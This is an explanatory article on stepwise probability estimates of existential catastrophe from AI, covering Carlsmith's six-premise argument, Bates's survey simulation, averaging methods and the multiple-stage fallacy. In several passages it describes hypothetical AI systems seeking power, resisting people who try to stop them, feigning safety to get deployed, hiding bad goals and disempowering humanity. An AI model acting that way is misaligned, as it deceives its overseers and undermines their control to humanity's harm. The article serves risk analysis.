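# Uncertainty about model structure in stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe

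## What is a stepwise estimate of AI catastrophe?

A stepwise estimate of AI catastrophe is a probability reached by splitting the path to catastrophe into stages, judging how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. The catastrophe is usually an existential one, which means human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. No such event has ever happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from the rate of past cases. A stepwise estimate relies instead on judgements about narrower questions, which more people are able to make. Few people have a considered view on whether AI will end human control of the future by 2070, but many more have a view on whether companies will want AI systems that can plan, or on whether governments would manage to contain a system that had begun stealing money.

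### The multiplication rule

The arithmetic rests on conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Write P(A) for the probability of A, and P(B | A) for the probability of B supposing that A is true. Then the probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The forum essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* contains a two-stage example based on forecasts, now out of date, from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, an AI failure would be the cause. Multiplying the two gives about a 17% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe.

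Suppose a forecaster overlooked the word "if" in the Metaculus question and estimated how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe at all. Her answer should be 17%, which already accounts for the chance that no catastrophe happens. If she then multiplied it by 38%, she would count that chance twice and get less than 7%.

Longer chains work the same way. The probability that A, B and C all happen is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), and the pattern continues for any number of stages. This rule is a theorem, and it holds even when the stages are not independent, as long as each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier stages happening.

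### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, from April 2021, which sets out an argument that advanced AI will permanently disempower humanity and assigns a probability to each premise. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, now works at the AI company Anthropic.

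The worry behind the argument is that an AI system that plans well and has the wrong objective may have a reason to acquire money, computers or influence, and to resist the people who try to stop it, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does not qualify because, although it plans, it models only the game.

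The table gives the premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's probabilities and the running product. The labels come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), who calls this a leading formulation of the argument.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
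| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
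| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Thorstad states the premises as six separate claims, without their conditions. This does no harm when he is looking for a premise to reject, but multiplying their probabilities in that form would be a mistake. For example, Carlsmith's 65% for the power-seeking premise, that AI systems do a trillion dollars' worth of damage, is so high because it assumes that APS systems exist, that people badly want them, and that the dangerous ones are much easier to build than the safe ones. In those circumstances, he expects the less careful developers to go ahead and the others to feel pressure to follow. By his estimates, the probability that the first four premises all hold is only about 14%.

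The two 40% figures lower the total most. The premise about alignment difficulty concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet, and designers may be able to control many of those. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways under any physically possible circumstances. He also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires a dangerous system to look good enough to deploy. It could do this by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith considers that a fairly specific behaviour that developers will probably be looking out for.

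He hesitates about disempowerment because a trillion dollars in damage falls far short of it. That is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world recovers from such losses. A large incident might well lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements, and humans would have other AI systems to help them. But he also notes that society can watch a problem grow for years and still fail to fix it.

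Carlsmith argues less for the remaining numbers. The 65% for possibility is his own forecast, drawing on studies at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives the incentives premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work just as well. He says that he had not thought much about the last premise.

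The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises. A shorter version of the argument in his appendix also gives about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He left the six stage probabilities unchanged, so they still multiply to about 5%, and he did not say in the note which of them he would change.

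### What the number covers

Carlsmith takes his idea of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In Carlsmith's looser wording, it is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Extinction is the obvious case, but AI systems could take over without killing everyone, just as humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees without having wiped them out. Carlsmith allows that AI systems might gain most of their power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

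Carlsmith therefore separates disempowerment from catastrophe. Whether humans have lost control is a question of fact, but whether that loss is a catastrophe also depends on what the AI systems do next and on what one values. Thorstad lists several ways to deny that it would be one. Perhaps our replacements would be wiser and more numerous than we are, or perhaps creating happy people who would otherwise never have lived does not make the world better. Carlsmith assigns a 5% probability to all such possibilities combined.

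His total is also limited to catastrophes that happen by 2070 and that come about because AI systems seek power their designers did not intend them to have. It excludes a permanent tyranny set up by a government using obedient AI, as well as any takeover in 2080. The 5% therefore does not imply a 95% chance that AI turns out well. Carlsmith's later figure is for a slightly different outcome. When he announced a shortened version of the report, he put the chance that he will live to see humanity permanently and involuntarily disempowered by AI at more than 10%. Here he replaces the year 2070 with his own lifetime and does not mention existential catastrophe.

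Other estimates from late 2026 vary enormously, and they concern different events and dates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*. Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks there is about a 50% chance that humanity is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030, unless developers deliberately slow down. Faisal (2026), *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, includes that condition, but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits it. Harford compares Hubinger's figure with the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. When it launched in September, the median forecast of four models was a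 0.47% chance by 2030 and 6% by 2050 of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Harford gives under 5% for 2050, perhaps because the dashboard is updated weekly. The institute's panel of human experts gave lower estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

Jurkovic's figure for 2030 is about a hundred times AIRO's. Much of that gap must be real disagreement, but some of it arises because the two forecasts cover different events. Jurkovic's includes an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive, which this AIRO forecast does not. AIRO's includes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild, though that might not be an existential catastrophe. Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume, even when one panel is forecasting one kind of event.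 In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1%, more than ten times as much, if it is rapid.

### Three doubts about the same number

Suppose that two readers agree on the event and the date. They can still doubt Carlsmith's 5% for quite different reasons.

Readers may accept the stages but doubt the probabilities assigned to them, which is parameter uncertainty. A reader who thinks that APS systems are now certain to be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. Thorstad argues for lower probabilities. He says that the premises on alignment difficulty and power-seeking both rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue power because power is useful to them all. In his view,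 usefulness is not enough. Money would help most people get what they want, but few of them rob banks, because they care about other things too. Still fewer seek permanent control over everyone else, which is the degree of power-seeking that the argument needs. A reader persuaded by this might cut those two probabilities to, say, 20% and 30%, which would lower the product to about 1.2%.

Some of Thorstad's evidence is less convincing than this distinction. He asked GPT-4o, an older chatbot, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will be too literal-minded to understand an instruction, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would act over a long period with real resources. Thorstad also grants that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

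A reader may instead accept all of Carlsmith's judgements but doubt his choice of stages. The structure of an estimate is the choice of stages, their order, and whether the outcome requires all of them or only one. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which structure fits the world. Carlsmith's structure is conjunctive, meaning that the model counts a catastrophe only if every listed condition holds. He warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the overall probability, whether or not it adds a real obstacle. But he also points out that using very few premises can hide real obstacles.

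Finally, a model may have omitted routes, which are ways for the outcome to happen without passing through the model's stages. Carlsmith accepts that there are such routes, so he calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity in a world where nobody had a strong incentive to build one. The incentives premise would then be false, but the disaster could still happen. Better estimates of the six probabilities would not add this case to the total, because their product counts only the futures in which all six premises are true.

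## Does putting ranges on the stage probabilities already cover the doubt?

Few people who assign 65% to a premise about the year 2070 would call 60% or 75% unreasonable. They can express this doubt by replacing each number with a range, or with a probability distribution that shows how plausible each value in the range is. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends explicit distributions for estimating AI risk, and cites Carlsmith's report as an example of what probabilistic methods can do.

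Ranges express parameter uncertainty. They vary the numbers that go into the formula but not the formula itself, so any doubt about its structure remains. Even with parameter uncertainty, ranges help less than one might expect.

### Independent ranges leave the total unchanged

Carlsmith gives 40% both to alignment difficulty and to disempowerment. Suppose a forecaster keeps his other four numbers but thinks each of these two is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, which still averages 40%. If the two doubts are independent, the four possible combinations are equally likely and give totals of 0.3%, 2.2%, 2.2% and 15.7%. Their average is 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's original total.

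This holds for any number of stages and any width of range. Write E[X] for the expected value of X, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. If the stage probabilities X₁, X₂, … Xₙ are uncertain but independent, then

E[X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[Xₙ].

The ranges do change the spread. Three of the forecaster's four combinations fall below 5.1%, and one lies far above it.

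Independence here refers to the forecaster's errors, not to the stages, whose probabilities are already conditional on the earlier ones. Learning that one number was too low would often be a reason to raise another. For example, if AI systems turn out to be much better at deceiving people than she expected, both 40% figures should probably go up.

Correlation of this kind changes the overall probability. Take two stages, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. If they vary independently, the possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.25. If they move together, the only possible products are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41.

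A careful forecaster can reach 41% without any ranges. She gives the first stage 50%. If it happens, she should be 90% confident that she is in the world where both probabilities are high. Her probability for the second stage is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. Someone who enters 50% for both stages has not updated her second estimate to reflect that the first stage happened.

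### Bates's simulation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist posting online as Froolow, argued that putting ranges on the stage probabilities matters a great deal. He wrote it for a contest run by a grantmaker, the Future Fund. The Fund wanted to know how likely an out-of-control AI is to cause a catastrophe if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking. Its own estimate was 15%, and it had said that a figure as low as 3% would substantially change its plans.

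Bates searched two forums for models that assign a probability to every step. He found Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that kept Carlsmith's stages but changed the probabilities. Because the Fund's question was conditional on AGI being built and had no 2070 cutoff, he surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten for new estimates. Forty-two people answered, and 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. He used Carlsmith's stages but dropped the one about feasibility and added one to exclude deliberate misuse.

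| Stage, given AGI and the earlier stages | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
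| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens despite the many places they could seemingly live. For each of the six stages, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, so the answers usually came from several people. It then multiplied the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times and treated each product as the level of risk in a world we might inhabit.

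About half of the totals were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. His headline figure, a kind of average of all the totals, was 1.6%.

The totals bunch at the low end because high answers cannot make up for low ones. Six stages at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is lowered to 10%, the total drops to 0.8%. Raising another to 100% then brings the total up to only 1.3%.

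### Which average gives the betting odds?

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 totals is 9.65%, six times the headline, for which Bates used the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, which Bates then converts back into a probability. Because this average responds to ratios, a world with a risk of 0.01% lowers it much more than a world with a risk of 1%, although the two risks differ by less than one percentage point and have almost the same effect on the arithmetic mean.

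A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in the judging, objected that only the arithmetic mean gives fair betting odds. He described a game that a player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player considers these rates equally likely, so her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. She can take a bet that pays $80 if she wins and costs her $20 if she loses, which is worth taking if her chance of winning is above 20%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so she should accept. Going by the geometric mean of odds, which is about 9%, she should refuse. But if she played many times, with a newly chosen second coin each time, she would win a quarter of the games and gain $5 a game on average.

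Another commenter found the same problem in Bates's results. In the simulation, there was a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. Such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the total probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

Bates answered that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and saw no principled reason to insist on either. Both were summaries, he said, and his point was about the distribution. He imagined a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder mentions that any house wired by a certain bad electrician has a 50% chance, and every other house has a 1% chance. The owner of a safe house can save money on insurance, while the owner of a dangerous one should sell or rewire, and neither should act as though the risk were 10%.

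The owner therefore has good reason to find out who did the wiring, but until she does, an insurer should still charge her for a 10% risk. The example also depends on a real fact, who the electrician was, that separates the high risk from the low one. A 10% risk can be split into equal chances of 1% and 19%, or into a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%, and the 10% figure alone gives no reason to prefer either split. A split is useful for planning if it corresponds to a fact that people could discover or cannot change. In Bates's simulation, the spread comes from disagreement among 42 respondents, and it is not obvious what fact about the world would separate the low totals from the high ones.

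Bates's claim about living in a world with a risk below 3% can therefore be true of the simulation without lowering the probability of catastrophe. The claim describes the median, and the mean is three times higher because a minority of the simulated worlds are very dangerous. In the Fermi paradox, the expected number of alien civilisations can be in the billions even if there is a good chance that there are none, because the number of civilisations and the probability of finding any are different quantities. Bates's totals, however, are already probabilities of catastrophe, so averaging them gives the probability of catastrophe.

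Because the computer draws each answer independently, the arithmetic mean can be found without a simulation, by averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages. When a commenter suggested this, Bates did it and got 9.74%, practically the same as the 9.65% from 5,000 runs. He put the small difference down to missing answers. The higher product of 18.7% comes from the same survey, but its stage averages are geometric means of odds, which give more weight to answers very close to 100%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is therefore due in good part to which average Bates used at which step, and he was wrong to present it as the effect of admitting uncertainty.

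### What mixing the answers removes

Open Philanthropy, which ran a later contest on the same theme, gave the essay a third prize. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. Commenters on the announcement resumed the argument about averages. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the headline figure should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders at first suspected a sleight of hand, but became less critical after rereading the essay and agreed with Jaime Sevilla that the assumption of independent stages was the greater error.

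Sevilla has a point. Someone who is optimistic about alignment may well be optimistic about containment too, and drawing each answer from a random respondent breaks the link between those answers. Bates could check how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the products.

| How the six answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
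| Each answer from a random respondent | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| All six from the same respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. Bates accepted that mixing different people's answers might be lowering his result by about half, but he did not think this was a fatal problem when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. Some of the correlation between a person's answers may reflect temperament rather than anything about AI, though nobody in the discussion had a way to tell how much. Removing that part would improve the estimate.

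Sevilla argued that the geometric mean of odds has the best record for pooling people's forecasts of complex events, and that Bates should have applied it to each respondent's overall probability. That is a reasonable defence of using the method to combine opinions, but it does not support the 1.6%, because a total built from six different people's answers does not represent any one person's opinion. Bates acknowledged that almost everyone in his survey put the risk above 1.6%.

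Sevilla's approach gives 2.3% when each person's overall probability is the product of their six answers. The same kind of average gives 23.2%, ten times as much, when it uses the overall probabilities people gave when Bates asked for them directly. A few very low answers may explain part of that gap, since they compound when multiplied. In one rerun, Bates removed the most extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, and his 1.6% estimate rose to around 7%. But respondents may also have failed to condition each answer on the earlier stages, or may have had in mind catastrophes that the six stages leave out, and wider ranges would not correct for either problem.

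### Carlsmith's own range

Carlsmith tested his estimate more simply, by entering low-end values for all six premises and then high-end values, which gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. The inputs need not be extreme to produce this range, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

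Setting all the premises low, or all of them high, assumes that they are perfectly correlated. Carlsmith also tried sampling the premises from distributions, which narrowed the range somewhat because six independent draws rarely all land at the same end. He noted that the sampling missed some correlations. How far the average moves from his central estimate depends on those correlations and on how plausible each end is, and Carlsmith does not say how likely he thinks each end is. Someone who thought the two ends equally likely, with nothing in between, would have to put the risk at about 20%, four times his central estimate.

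### Every simulated world has the same stages

All these exercises multiply the same list of stages. In each of Bates's 5,000 worlds, catastrophe requires six things to happen. However wide the ranges are, no world has a catastrophe after one of the six fails. Bates said that his results held only under quite specific structural assumptions, and he was worried about the assumption that there is a single AGI. He wrote that the model badly misdescribes the situation if containing one system does not mean containing the next.

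He did try merging some of the stages, leaving four. Very low overall probabilities became less common, and the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. But the shorter model still assumes that catastrophe requires every stage, so the test examines the effect of using fewer stages, not whether all of them are necessary.

Having no view about the numbers does not avoid the problem either, because the answer still depends on how the model is arranged. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a different model of AI risk, built from layers of protection. She argues that a person with no view about the layers should reach a higher probability of doom than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

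One of Bates's commenters illustrated how much an estimate can depend on the way its probabilities are combined. He filled six stages with random numbers between 10% and 90%, which contain no information about AI. They average 50%, so their expected product is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%. If the same numbers were the probabilities of six independent dangers, each enough to cause catastrophe, the expected probability of catastrophe would be 98.4%.

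## Why does the choice of stages change the answer?

On average, Bates's respondents put the overall risk ten times as high as their six stage probabilities implied. Consistent answers would leave no gap, provided the six stages cover every way for the catastrophe to happen. If a catastrophe happens exactly when A, B and C all happen, a forecaster can estimate the three in order, merge the first two, or start from C and work backwards. The multiplication rule gives the same overall probability each time.

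Splitting a stage should not change the total either, because the probabilities of the two new stages must multiply to the old one. A stage at 80% splits into two equal stages of about 89% each. But 80% may also seem sensible for each new stage, which would make their product only 64%.

### Silver's six stages for Trump

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He expected party leaders to go to great lengths to stop a candidate they saw as unreliable and unelectable. Silver assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which comes to about 1.6% (quoted in Hot Air, *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, 2015).

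By March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. On Silver's numbers for the two remaining stages, his chance was only 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many stages, multiply their probabilities, and get a result that is much too low. He accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015, but he objected to the 25% and described three mistakes that can produce such numbers.

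One mistake is to estimate the probability of a stage without assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 competing for delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already won several contests he was expected to lose. Even people who know they should assume the earlier stages find it hard, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

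A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a forecaster in 2015 sees a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, who has a 45% chance of passing each. She gives the first stage about 50%, as Silver did. But each success makes it more likely that Trump is strong, so her probabilities for the later stages rise to 53%, 59%, 66%, 74% and 80%. Her probability that he passes all six is 6%, nearly four times Silver's. If Trump passes the first four stages, she gives him a 59% chance of passing the other two.

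Another mistake is being reluctant to give any stage a high probability. A market price of 74% for Trump's nomination implies something like a 90% chance that he would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky pointed out how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market to support them. With enough stages, cautious-sounding probabilities can make almost any outcome look unlikely. If the correct total is 90% and there are 24 equally probable stages, each stage needs a probability of 99.6%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will get a total of at most 29%. A sceptic who wants a low total will also be tempted to list more stages.

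The last mistake is to treat optional stages as required. The article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place. This can also be described as poor conditioning. If the sixth stage means "does not lose at the convention", then Trump did pass it, and a candidate with a majority of delegates should have been given a close to 100% chance of doing so.

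Trump's victory does not show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The contrast between 25% and 74% is better evidence, though bettors in March knew how convincingly Trump had won, while Silver's figure also had to cover cases where he only narrowly got through. Silver later decided that 2% had been too low, writing in a May 2016 retrospective, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Grindley reports in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* that Silver had not derived the early estimate from data. The case is therefore a warning about entering 50% six times, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone thinks hard about each stage.

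### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky called a post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman estimated the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) would work for him. He listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, although he had said so only in a footnote. He left out alternative routes because he thought only one was likely, scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He gave reviving the body less than 0.1%, because the chemicals used to protect it are so toxic. He also said he had not been looking for an excuse to say no, since he had set a threshold before he started and would have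 signed up for cryonics if the estimate had exceeded it.

Kaufman conceded that his first version had too many categories of "other" problems, which together gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unnamed reasons. He also agreed that it is very hard to reason as if one had really seen the earlier steps succeed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would make most of the later obstacles smaller too. Kaufman would have needed to think of explanations like this for around 30 steps.

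Kaufman still thinks the method is good in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will buy, by multiplying the rates at which people move from one step to the next, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. Going through the steps also helps with the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their plans to go more smoothly than they do. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used such breakdowns all the time.

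The business example is less reassuring for AI than it sounds. A company can measure what share of the customers who reach the fourth step go on to the fifth, so its figure is already conditional on the first four. A forecaster of AI takeover has to imagine that the earlier stages have happened and then estimate the chance of the next one.

### Carlsmith's shorter version

Nobody in these arguments disputes the multiplication rule, and a LessWrong commenter joked that people who think it is false commit the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The mistakes are in the probabilities that people multiply or in the list of stages. Those mistakes don't imply that guessing the total directly would be more accurate.

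Carlsmith's warning about using very few premises applies to such guesses too. He later gave the extreme example of predicting that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. A forecaster ought to count every unlikely part of that prediction. People can fail to do this even with two parts. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge A and B together to be more likely than A alone, though it can't be. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the error to random noise in people's estimates, which would make it most common when the two true probabilities are close together.

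Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises to check whether the number of premises was affecting his answer. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to the dangerous ones being much easier to build, and 20% to their disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%, the same as before.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, was only partly reassured. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observed that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up with a final probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between these two figures.

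A forecaster who simply gave each premise a probability of about 50% would have gone from 1.6% to 12.5% when the number of premises was halved from six to three, while Carlsmith's total hardly moved. But he had deliberately tried to keep his versions consistent, so their agreement is not independent evidence. He said the exercise probably did little to remove bias, because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

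Carlsmith also reworded both versions positively, asking how likely it is that each thing will *not* go wrong. The answers imply about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He wanted to counter a habit of treating scepticism as a virtue and giving low probabilities to whatever claim is being considered. Soares objected that this doesn't address the number of stages. In the positive wording, any one piece of good news is enough for survival, so a person who answers 50% at each of six stages gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, the same 1.6% risk as before. He would rather compare Carlsmith's argument with one in which survival also requires several things to go right.

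Soares filled in both of Carlsmith's lists with his own probabilities.

| Version | Carlsmith's probabilities | Total | Soares's probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% | 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95%, 100% | 69% |
| Three premises | 65%, 35%, 20% | 4.6% | 85%, 95%, 95% | 77% |

Soares is certain that there will be strong incentives, so the two lists describe the same event for him, but his totals differ by eight points. Part of the difference comes from the last premise of the short version, which he gave 95%, while the three premises that replace it in the long version multiply to 90%. He had guessed this would happen, and took it as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

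Carlsmith's total, by contrast, is slightly higher with more stages. He gave the last premise of the short version 20%, and the three that replace it in the longer version multiply to 25%. The short version should have the higher total, since it also counts catastrophes that happen without strong incentives. More stages do not always lower the answer, at least when the estimator is watching for that effect.

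Each man's inconsistencies are much smaller than the gap between their estimates. Soares gets 69% from the same six stages that give Carlsmith 5%, so the choice of stages explains little of their disagreement. They disagree partly about facts. Soares expects advanced AI sooner, thinks alignment is harder, and doubts that many AI systems will be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. They may also differ in how they condition each stage on the earlier ones. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of raising his 40% for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be more closely linked to worlds of full disempowerment than he had assumed. Raising it to 60% would bring his total to 7.7%.

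Carlsmith also suggested that if one underlying fact would make all the stages more likely, the forecaster should make that fact a premise. In Trump's case, the premise might be that he is a really effective campaigner, and the two-candidate model above takes roughly this approach. For AI, the premises Carlsmith suggested included very fast progress, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon advanced AI arrives, so he did not expect every pair of stages to be strongly linked.

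### Pushing a total up

The same mistakes can make an estimate too high. If any one of n independent routes is enough for catastrophe, and each has probability p, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten routes at 10% each give about 65%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 10% for any route can therefore reach a high total just by thinking of more routes.

In Kaufman's example, someone might say 50% for "we go to war", and then also say 50% for war with Russia and 50% for war with China. Unless the two wars can only happen together, the last two answers imply that war is more than 50% likely.

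Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, describes a forecaster who splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. Together these estimates imply a 63% chance of doom, though each one sounds cautious. By 2093 people would have decades of evidence about whether such AI was dangerous, so the probability for that year should depend heavily on whether they had survived until then. A forecaster who fills in 99% regardless makes Silver's mistake in the opposite direction.

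Harms uses the example against a 2.6% estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Soares and Yudkowsky's book, reached that figure by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he was conditioning on the failure of every earlier safeguard. He also noted that even 90% at each of five stages gives only 59%. Harms replies that it is easier to state this condition than to imagine it, and that people fail to imagine it when they fall back on a general sense of uncertainty at each stage. But we can't tell from the 2.6% alone whether Bentham's Bulldog did this. He gives AI a 70% chance of turning out aligned by default, which would justify a low total if it is right.

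People seldom list many alternative routes to catastrophe and give each a probability. They are more likely to call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", which leaves a reader with no probabilities to check.

### The argument over Carlsmith's 80%

In 2025 Yudkowsky brought up Carlsmith's estimate again in a LessWrong thread, *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. He called it a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" that gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter replied that this misstated the premise. Carlsmith's 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a term with a much stricter definition than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

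The commenter would have said about 90%, but agreed that Carlsmith had committed the fallacy, because AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. A third participant thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet on it, counting spending of more than $1 billion a year as a strong incentive. Others objected to Yudkowsky's suggestion that the error had been obvious at the time, since mistakes often look obvious only in hindsight.

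This objection to Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives combines two criticisms. If his 80% is too low, it should be raised, though even 100% would increase his total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. If AI can take over without strong incentives, the premise isn't required, and changing its probability won't fix the estimate.

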